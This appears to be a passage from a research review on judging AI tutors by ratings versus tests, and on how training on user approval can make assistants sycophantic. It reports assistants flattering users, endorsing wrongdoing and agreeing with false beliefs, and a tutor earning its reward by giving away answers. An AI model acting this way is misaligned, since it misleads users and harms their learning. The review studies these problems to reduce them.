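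In 2007, Marsh defended ratings and considered the comparison of parallel sections perhaps the strongest support for them. Benton and Cashin reached a similar view in 2012. Both relied on the earlier meta-analyses, so neither answers the criticism about small studies. Defenders also point out, correctly, that students see far more of a teacher's work than any inspector does. But the students in the Harvard experiment misjudged which kind of class had taught them more, right after sitting through the classes.

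Abrami and d'Apollonia, who also defended ratings, responded in 1999 to the charge that ratings push teachers to lower their standards. They argued that standards can also be too high for students to learn well, and that ratings help identify teachers who find the right balance. This may be true of some teachers, but if highly rated teachers had generally found the standard at which students learn most, their sections should have done better on the shared exam.

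A stronger defence of ratings is that a shared exam may give good teachers little chance to stand out. If everyone teaches the same syllabus from the same textbook, students in different sections may learn about the same amount, and even accurate ratings would then correlate weakly with exam scores. An exam also misses some things that students may value for good reason, such as a new interest in the subject. This defence is a reason not to call ratings worthless, but it doesn't justify using them in place of a test.

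Even critics of learners' ratings accept that they can give teachers feedback on their work. Ana can't reliably judge how much algebra a tutor has taught her, but she can say that its hints were too long to read or that its sympathy annoyed her.

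## Judging language-model tutors by empathy scores and by tests

Older emotionally responsive tutors chose from messages their designers had written. A tutor built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes its own replies, so a designer can make it respond to emotion by adding a few sentences to its instructions. Researchers can then generate hundreds of sympathetic replies and have people or other programs score them, which is much quicker than teaching students and testing them. Zhang and colleagues complain that most evaluations of language-model tutors measure learning and ignore how students feel. But two recent studies of tutors built to respond to emotion did not measure learning.

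### How an emotion gets into the instructions

MathBuddy, a maths tutor, uses one program to label the student's typed message as bored, engaged or neutral, and another to label her face on a webcam as happy, sad, angry and so on. The software combines these labels into a single rating of positive, neutral or negative, giving more weight to recent expressions. It then adds the rating to the language model's instructions, which are to motivate the student if her emotion is negative and challenge her if it is positive or neutral.

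If Ana sighed at her third set of red bars, the model would probably get a note that her emotion was negative and an instruction to motivate her. It would get the same instruction if she were bored by work that was too easy, because MathBuddy's instructions list boredom, confusion and frustration together as negative emotions. The model would have to infer from the conversation that her problem was the bracket.

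MathBuddy's emotion labels were also often wrong. When 30 people tried the tutor and then corrected its labels, 60% of the labels were right. It caught 98% of negative emotions, but only 57% of its negative labels were correct. It recognised just 15% of neutral moments, because it ignores a neutral reading whenever the face or the text suggests anything else. As a result, it tried to motivate many people who did not feel bad.

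### What MathBuddy's 23-point gain measures

*MathBuddy* reports a "massive 23 point performance gain" from modelling students' emotions. The developers had language models write the tutor's next reply in existing tutoring conversations. A reward model, which is a program trained to score replies, then compared each new reply with the one already in the dataset. The points measure how often it preferred the new reply, not how students performed on a maths test.

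| Language model | Short instructions, without / with emotion | Detailed instructions, without / with emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-SocraticLM | 30% / 37% | 33% / 35% |
| Llemma-7B | 38% / 38% | 41% / 42% |
| LearnLM 2.0 | 59% / 82% | 46% / 46% |

The 23 points come from one of the six comparisons. With the same language model and more detailed teaching instructions, the gain disappeared.

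A panel of four other language models also judged the replies on eight qualities, such as whether they located the student's mistake and whether they sounded encouraging. LearnLM's overall score rose from 0.85 to 0.88 with the short instructions and from 0.73 to 0.74 with the detailed ones. Its tone already had a perfect score without information about emotion, so the panel could not have detected any improvement in tone. In the developers' comparison, the panel's verdicts on tone matched human labels 70% of the time.

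Another of the developers' tests suggests that telling the model how to respond to an emotion mattered more than telling it what the emotion was. With detailed instructions, telling the Qwen model only what the student felt cut its success rate from 33% to 12%. Also telling it what to do about the feeling raised the rate to 35%. The developers did not test the same instructions with a randomly chosen emotion, though this would be easy to do with a language model.

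The 30 people who tried MathBuddy were aged 15 to 55, and most belonged to the university that built it. Each had two sessions of up to ten minutes, one on geometry and one on probability. The tutor used its estimates of their emotions in one session but not the other, in random order. Participants generally rated the tutor higher when it used the estimates. Their positive facial expressions also lasted slightly longer, at 1.14 seconds on average compared with 0.93 (p = .046), but this was the only significant result among the three kinds of expression. Smiles are a doubtful sign of progress, since students who smiled more in Whitehill and colleagues' card-game experiment learned less.

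Participants took a six-question test before and after the two sessions, but *MathBuddy* does not report the scores. Its passage headed "Empathetic responses enhances user learning" describes participants' facial expressions. The scores would be weak evidence anyway, because six questions on two topics leave about three for each version of the tutor.

### Replies to posed faces

In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) gave tutors more detailed information about the learner's face. Their software measures facial muscle movements and adds descriptions of them, such as "moderately knitting eyebrows", to the tutor's instructions. In another version, the software shows the tutor the video frame with the strongest expression.

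The language model GPT-5.1 played the student, so no real students took part. It usually said nothing and chose a facial expression from videos of people who had posed for the camera. The tutors were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers generated 960 conversations of five turns each. At every turn, they also gave the same conversation to tutors without a description of the face, so that raters could compare replies to the same moment.

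Five people judged replies from 300 of the conversations, and GPT-5.1 judged replies from all of them. The main question was which reply responded better to the emotional or cognitive state shown in the student's face. A score of 1 means every rater preferred the tutor with the written description, and −1 means every rater preferred the one without it. The average human scores were 0.51 for Claude, 0.35 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for Gemini.

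This result is almost inevitable, because a tutor that cannot see a silent student's face can respond to her expression only by luck. The study mainly confirms that language models use a description of the expression when they get one. That is useful to know, since a description can't help students if the tutor ignores it, but using it is only an early step toward higher test scores.

Human raters also judged which reply taught better, and they did not consistently rate replies that responded to facial expressions as worse. Their judgments of teaching correlated less with GPT-5.1's (0.42) than their judgments of empathy did (0.53). Feng and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the human ratings, and they leave the effect on learning to future work. A simulated student cannot be used to measure that effect, because it has no lasting knowledge to test a week later.

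### Teachers' ratings and the label on the tutor

Language models can sound empathetic even without a detector. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues hired 35 people who reported teaching experience and showed them the openings of 210 pairs of maths tutoring conversations. In each pair, one conversation had a human tutor and the other had a language-model tutor, while a language model played the student in both. The raters did not know that any machine was involved.

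On empathy, 80% of raters preferred the language-model tutor more often than the human one, but the average preference was small. Five raters judged each pair, and the average score was 0.65 on a scale from −5 (all preferred the human) to 5 (all preferred the machine). Raters also agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.25). The human tutors may have shown less empathy than they would with a real student, because they knew that their student was a program and had no real discouragement to relieve.

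The conciseness ratings show how one impression can affect another. Raters found the language-model tutor more concise, although its full conversation had more turns in 135 of the 210 pairs. They saw only the first five turns and had to consider how much progress the tutor made, so they may have been judging something other than length. Still, if raters can judge a longer conversation to be more concise, they may also judge a less effective one to be better teaching.

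Pal Chowdhury and colleagues also had three language models judge the same pairs. The models favoured the language-model tutor much more strongly than people did on all four qualities, and their scores for individual pairs had little relation to the human ones. This is a reason to be cautious about MathBuddy's panel, which consisted entirely of language models.

Blind ratings may also overstate how cared for a real student would feel, because she usually knows her tutor is a machine. In *"Can a Robot Really Care About Me?"* (2026), Vu, Shi and Hsu gave 27 computing students two half-hour text-chat sessions, one with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor. The same person wrote the replies in both.

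Students rated their relationship with the tutor at a median of 19 out of 24 when they thought it was human and 16 when they thought it was AI (p = .038). Enjoyment scores were 11 and 10 out of 12, respectively (p = .048). Neither difference remained significant after correction for the four comparisons, but the interviews were consistent with these differences, with eleven students questioning whether an AI could offer genuine care or connection. Students felt equally competent whether they thought the tutor was human or AI, and some felt more pressure to avoid mistakes when they thought it was human.

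Vu and colleagues' study suggests that warm words may do less for students' feelings when they come from a machine. If kindness works by changing how a student feels, that would weaken its effect on learning too, though the study did not test learning. The effect of an instruction such as "try the bracket with a number in place of x" should depend less on who seems to be giving it.

### Good practice scores and poor exam scores

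Trials that tested students show why judging a tutor's replies is not enough. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. All three then took an exam without AI.

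| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, compared with students without AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, compared with students without AI | 17% lower | Little different |
| What students believed | They had learned as much as the others | They had done significantly better |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students did not notice the harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that they felt they had learned as much as their classmates. Students with GPT Tutor were also too optimistic. In both groups, practice scores and students' own impressions were more favourable than the exam results.

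Neither program was designed to respond to emotion, so the trial did not directly test the effects of sympathy. But it shows what can happen when a tutor relieves a student's difficulty by giving her the answer, as Ana's tutor did when it let her copy the solution. A panel judging GPT Base's replies one at a time might have found them clear, correct and kind.

Ratings can also overstate the value of a good explanation. In an online experiment, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than seeing the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably improve learning. Adding a language model's personalised explanation of the student's error brought no detectable further benefit. Similarly, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of trials, reports that a tutor called Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged but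 gave them no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

### StudentBench's ratings and learning gains

Language-model tutors can nevertheless teach well. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,383 adults, most of them students, to spend an hour preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, with an AI or human tutor, or to watch unrelated videos. Participants took, without help, a 27-question maths or verbal test before and after the hour.

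Students with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and students with human tutors gained 7.0 points more. The researchers would count the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 4.1 points of zero, a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors were 0.6 points behind, with an interval from 2.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, so they met the standard. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than a nonsignificant difference would be.

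The interval depends on only nine human tutors for each subject. The researchers could not establish equivalence on the verbal test alone. They also had no group that practised GRE problems without a tutor, so practice itself may account for much of the gain. They did not test whether the gain lasted.

The human tutors taught by video call and could hear a student hesitate or sigh, while the AI tutors had only typed messages and no emotion detector. The equal gains suggest that these signals gave the human tutors no large advantage, as VanLehn's figures did for older tutors. But the two kinds of tutoring differed in many other ways, so the AI tutors may have made up for the missing emotional information with, for instance, better practice problems. All the AI tutors were instructed to be encouraging and use supportive language, and no group got a less encouraging version, so the trial did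 not test whether the encouragement helped.

After the hour and before the final test, students with AI tutors rated how helpful the conversation had been for their learning, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average rating, 4.33, which was significantly higher than the ratings of 6 of the other 11 tutors. But learning gains ranged only from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the differences among the 12 tutors were well within what chance could produce (p = .755).

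One explanation is that students were rating something other than learning, such as speed or friendliness. Another is that the test was too noisy to detect real differences that students noticed. The 12 average gains have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.2. With so little real variation, even perfectly accurate ratings would have matched the ranking by gains poorly.

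Northcutt and colleagues do not report a correlation between ratings and gains, but other researchers could calculate one from the data they released. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-highest gain, so the highest ratings were not obviously misleading.

Signs of good teaching did not predict the gains well either. The researchers searched the conversations for six behaviours that earlier studies had linked to learning, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Claude Opus 5 showed these behaviours most consistently but ranked tenth of the 12 tutors for learning gain. Its low rank may be due to chance, but the test results still do not support choosing a tutor by its transcripts.

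### When human supervisors changed the AI's messages

A British trial gives a closer view of how people respond to frustration in language-model tutoring. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Pupils who got a question wrong either received a pre-written hint or chatted with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching, drafted each message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

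The most demanding test was the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a chat with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's estimated advantage over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good.

The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. Most often, in 44.3% of the changes, they adjusted the pace to avoid frustrating the pupil. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer, and one supervisor said that pupils "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest". In another 19.5% of the changes, supervisors adjusted the tone or persona, for example to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. By these figures, they changed the pace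 of about one draft in nine and the tone or persona of about one in twenty.

These supervisors were doing the job of an emotionally responsive tutor. But no pupils got LearnLM's unedited messages, so we can't tell from the trial whether the supervisors' edits improved learning. Cutting short a line of questions may have kept a pupil working, or it may have spared her the effort that would have taught her most. In Deslauriers and colleagues' physics classes, students learned more from the lessons that frustrated them.

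Some of the changes made the tutor's messages less effusive. When supervisors changed only one or two characters, they nearly always removed or replaced an emoji, and one supervisor said that LearnLM's tendency to use emojis "comes across as a bit fake". A panel scoring messages for warmth might have preferred the originals.

Only 27 pupils completed the survey, too few for their ratings to be of much use. They rated the helpfulness of tutoring at 3.9 out of 5 and of hints at 3.6. After tutoring, over 90% of pupils correctly answered the question they had just got wrong, compared with 65% after a hint, so a large difference in immediate success came with a small and uncertain difference in ratings.

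### An experiment on a tutor's warmth

*When Warmth Hurts Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2026) comes closer to testing a tutor's manner on its own. The study compared four versions of an AI tutor that varied in sociability and agency, which usually means how far something seems to act with purposes of its own. Sociability improved how much students remembered, and agency improved transfer to new problems, but combining the two impaired transfer.

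The published summary of the conference poster omits the number of participants, the effect size and definitions of the two features. It also leaves unclear whether the combined version did worse than a tutor with neither feature or only worse than one with agency alone. The finding is therefore better grounds for further trials than for design decisions.

If it holds up, researchers could not test warmth once and assume that the result applies to every tutor. In an invented example, students score 50% on transfer problems with a tutor that has neither sociability nor agency, 50% with sociability alone, 60% with agency alone and 45% with both. Averaged over sociable and unsociable tutors, agency raises scores from 50% to 52.5%. But adding agency to a sociable tutor lowers scores by 5 points.

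The retention result also shows how the choice of test affects the conclusion. The sociable tutor would have done better in a trial that tested only recall of the lesson, but might not have in one that used new problems. Most of the trials in this section tested students soon after the teaching, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* finds much less evidence on lasting transfer than on short-term performance.

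Even a full account of Wang and Deng's experiment would not show whether responding to emotion improves learning, because the experiment tested sociability, which is different. MathBuddy varied its replies according to the emotions it detected, and its developers compared it with a version that ignored emotion, but they published only ratings and facial expressions.

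## What the evidence implies for assistants trained on approval

Ana gave five stars to the tutor that let her copy a solution, but her rating did not change how the tutor behaved. In contrast, developers train general assistants such as ChatGPT on approval, meaning any sign that a user likes a reply, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. If comfort raises approval more than it helps people, this training could produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure users even when that makes its replies less accurate or beneficial.

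### How preference training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

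Preference training supplies one of these signals. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that half of people will prefer each. A lead of one point means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring reply, and a lead of two points means 88%. The reward model can then score millions of new replies that nobody has read.

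Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what an assistant does after ideal training on such scores. The chance that it gives a particular reply is proportional to

(chance before training) × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Developers limit β so that the assistant doesn't drift too far from the original model.

### A reassuring reply that beats a correction

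Suppose Ana types 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 into a general assistant and asks whether she has expanded the bracket correctly. The assistant is equally likely to give any of three replies. In this invented example, a reply's score rises by 1.3 points for telling her she is right, 0.5 for making a needed correction, and 0.6 for including a kind remark.

| Reply | Score | Share before training | Share after training (β = 3) |
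|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you're doing really well!" | 1.3 | 33% | 61% |
| "No, the 3 has to multiply the 2 as well." | 0.5 | 33% | 6% |
| "Lots of people slip here. The 3 has to multiply the 2 as well." | 1.1 | 33% | 33% |

People prefer the false reassurance to the kind correction by only 55% to 45%, but training makes the reassurance nearly twice as common. They value the correction, but less than hearing that Ana is right, which an honest reply can't say because she is wrong.

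The result depends on small differences in preference. If the kind correction scored 1.5 instead of 1.1, the same training would lead the assistant to give it 63% of the time and the false reassurance 34% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes an assistant agree with false beliefs more often when agreeing replies tend to score higher than correcting ones. Only the average scores matter when training is gentle, but a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough when it is stronger. A model that almost always corrects the user changes little, because it rarely produces an agreeing reply for training to reward. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, agreeing replies often scored higher than correcting ones.

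### The argument from tutors to assistants

The case for worrying about assistants has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Responding to a user's emotions can raise approval without raising benefit.
2. Training rewards approval.
3. Users cannot easily see the benefit they missed.
4. Training can therefore favour comfort over help.

The conclusion says only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on how widely each premise holds.

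### When approval and benefit separate

Tutor trials give the first premise some support. The clearest case is the Harvard physics experiment, in which students rated the lectures more highly but learned less from them. However, that experiment compared teaching methods, not responses to emotion. Animated characters also raised motivation more than they raised learning.

But approval and learning sometimes rose together. Students liked Scooter and learned more with it, and people who gave a dull task a new meaning were more engaged and scored higher. Both reviews of animated characters found that the typical effect on learning was positive. If better teaching usually pleases people, training an assistant on approval should usually improve its teaching.

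This objection weakens the argument about training less than it weakens the claim that approval is worthless, because training selects for whatever scores highest. In Ana's example, approval and benefit are linked because corrections raise the score, but the highest-scoring reply is still the false one.

The evidence is more direct for personal advice than for tutoring. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 assistants 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the assistants endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

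The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. They randomly assigned each person to an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On seven-point scales, people whose behaviour was endorsed felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than the others. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

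Nobody checked who was at fault in these real conflicts, and a person who wasn't at fault may have no reason to apologise. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsement again made them less willing to make amends.

The comparison is a bigger problem because the other assistant disapproved of what people had done, so the experiments can't show whether endorsement made people stubborn or criticism made them contrite. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply published in Science, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but notes that questions about method and interpretation remain.

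*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism may explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

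Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral version. They did not become detectably humbler about their own opinions (d = 0.01) or feel better understood by other people (d = −0.08), and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

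That is close to the pattern in the first premise. Approval was higher for weeks, with no sign of the benefits people usually get from feeling understood. However, the study relied on self-reports and did not check whether people made better decisions.

### How strongly training rewards agreement

The best-known example of training on approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

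The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

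This shows that a version can pass a test of user approval and its developer can still regret it. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of users, and its account describes no experiment that removed only the new ratings signal.

A second objection comes from the data that developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta used a language model to grade how much replies in three public datasets agreed with the user. They then compared the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected.

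| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, choices by paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, choices by people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people like flattery and so train models to flatter.

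Weak preferences can still matter, because training amplifies them. Excluding ties, the crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, a lead of 0.36 points. If the same lead held for agreeing with a false claim, and the replies were otherwise equal, training with β = 3 would raise the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 74%. With the Community Alignment figures, it would rise to only 57%.

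The datasets also differ on the cases that matter most. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 23 percentage points. People in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2 points. The second premise is therefore true of only some preference data, and a developer can change the result by changing who compares the replies and what they are asked to judge.

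Developers also use language models as judges, and the instructions they give those judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy, and again with judges told to play those values down. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the first set of judges agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, the result is a reason for caution when training a tutor to score well with a panel like MathBuddy's, which judged whether replies sounded encouraging.

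### Whether users notice what they missed

Some users do notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about flattery in about 9% of the discussions of ChatGPT. One complaint was that praise for everything made the feedback meaningless. Other users valued the validation, and some used ChatGPT as a kind of therapy. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem with its update within days.

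People can also distinguish comfort from information. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). When 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

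Many users therefore know what they are choosing, and some may reasonably want it. But flattery is easier to notice than a missed benefit. Even so, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair". In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who had used the chat program as a crutch believed they had learned as much as their classmates.

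How well users can judge also depends on the task, and this is where the comparison with tutors starts to break down.

| Task | What counts as a benefit | When the user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | The program works | Often within minutes |
| Learning algebra | She can solve equations alone later | When she takes a test |
| Deciding whether to apologise to a friend | The friendship recovers | Perhaps never, because she sees the result of only one choice |
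| Talking after a bereavement | She feels less alone | Straight away |

A programmer whose code crashes has a good reason to press thumbs-down, however kind the reply was. For a grieving person, comfort may be most of the benefit, so approval is a much better guide to whether the reply helped than it is in teaching. Teaching also differs from many tasks because the student has to do the work herself. A complete cover letter helps someone who needs a job, but writing a student's whole essay for her does not help her learn to write.

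The tutor evidence therefore applies best to tasks such as studying, practising a skill and getting feedback on one's work, where the benefit comes later and depends on what the user learns or decides. On feedback, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that all the models it covers gave more excessive praise when users asked them to evaluate something.

### Whether warmth itself causes errors

So far, comfort and agreement have gone together. Designers of emotionally responsive assistants need to know whether an assistant can comfort learners without agreeing with them, because a tutor that is kind to Ana and still corrects her bracket would avoid the problem.

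Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on these replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

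| Question | Extra wrong answers from the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| With a statement that the user feels sad | 11.9 |
| With a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of the unchanged questions wrong, depending on the task, so the increase was large. The result for sadness is the most worrying for emotionally responsive assistants, because they would treat sad users most gently.

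Training a model on any new data can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth probably caused the errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on the original, unedited replies. The models still got worse, often by as much as those trained on warm replies. One model's accuracy on maths problems fell by 27 percentage points after training on the unedited replies and by 23 after training on the warm ones.

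The two control groups were trained on different data. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold replies were newly written by GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues' unedited replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse examples to learn from. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Their result shows that poorly matched training data can harm a model as much as training it to be warm, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models didn't get worse.

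Shi and colleagues' next experiment gives some support to both sides. They built a smaller dataset that resembled the test questions and compared training on replies that were always warm with training on replies whose tone suited the task, such as firm for false claims and warm for distress. Most of the damage disappeared with both kinds of reply. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the three models trained on always-warm replies fell by 23, 9 and 13 percentage points, while the same models trained on varied replies fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6. The varied replies had also taught the models to resist false claims, so tone may not be the only reason they did better.

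Experiments with people suggest that agreement matters more than a warm, human style. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately with 804 people. Agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but style had no significant effect on either. In the three-week study, the sycophantic and neutral assistants had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views.

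Developers therefore need to measure warmth and agreement separately. *FIGS* (2026) describes a way to check whether a test of sycophancy does this. A language model wrote two replies to each of 50 user messages, with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other agreed with the user. A good test should flag only the second, but an older one flagged some replies just for being warm. A developer who trained against that test might produce an assistant that is colder but no more honest.

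### A test a developer could run

None of these studies shows whether an assistant's response to emotion helps people do better later. A developer could find out by adapting the trials of tutors. Suppose a company wants its assistant to respond to frustration when it teaches adults to write spreadsheet formulas:

1. **Randomise people.** Chance assigns each learner to the responsive version or the plain one for the whole trial.
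2. **Change only the emotional behaviour.** Both versions give the same explanations and corrections.
3. **Measure performance later, without help.** A week after the last session, learners solve new spreadsheet problems with the assistant switched off.
4. **Record approval separately.** The company collects thumbs-up ratings and return visits but doesn't combine them with the test scores.
5. **Fix the decision rule in advance.** The company releases the responsive version only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations or more. It claims a gain in learning only if the whole interval is above zero.

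A loss of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The company might set a stricter limit for medical students than for hobbyists, but it has to set the limit before it sees the results, so that a rise in approval can't influence the choice.

The company needs about 800 test scores per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out that loss, if the two versions teach equally well and a pretest correlates at 0.7 with the final test. The confidence interval would then extend about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If a third of people skip the final test, the company has to recruit 2,400 learners in total.

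Suppose 78% of learners give the responsive version a thumbs-up and 70% give one to the plain version. The right decision still depends on the test:

| Effect on the later test, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.18 | Release it and say that it improves learning |
| −0.05 to 0.09 | Release it as more pleasant, with no claim about learning |
| −0.13 to 0.01 | Hold it back and test more people |
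| −0.19 to −0.05 | Redesign it |

A company that looked only at approval would release the responsive version in all four cases.

Learners need to be paid or given some other reason to take the final test. In *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 359 Dutch high school pupils, only about a fifth of conversations with the usual version of an AI tutor led to formal practice the same day.

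If customers will have the assistant's memory feature, the company should run the trial with it switched on. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The company should also repeat the trial after further training, which may teach a previously harmless version to favor reassurance over correction because reassurance gets more thumbs-up ratings.

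### Rewarding learning instead of approval

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the problem, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a reply, but long-term satisfaction still does not measure learning. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people found the sycophantic assistant more helpful throughout.

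OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over bad behaviour even if users like the new version. There is less evidence about how developers have changed training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

One such signal is a penalty for agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. If Ana's assistant could give only the false reassurance or the blunt correction, the penalty would be 0.8 points, equal to the reassurance's lead over the correction. But the developer must know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would also apply when the assistant rightly tells Ana that a line is correct.

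A more direct solution for teaching is to reward learning. Testing tutors on real students is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use simulated ones. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to write messages likely to lead to a correct next answer, as predicted by a model of students. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the reward depends on whether a simulated student can solve the problem after the conversation. A tutor can earn that reward by giving away the answer, so the researchers also had to reward good teaching.

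*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) made the test harder to cheat on. The simulated student tries a new version of the problem and can see what it wrote earlier, but not the tutor's messages. The reward is the student's normalised gain, the measure Hake used for physics courses.

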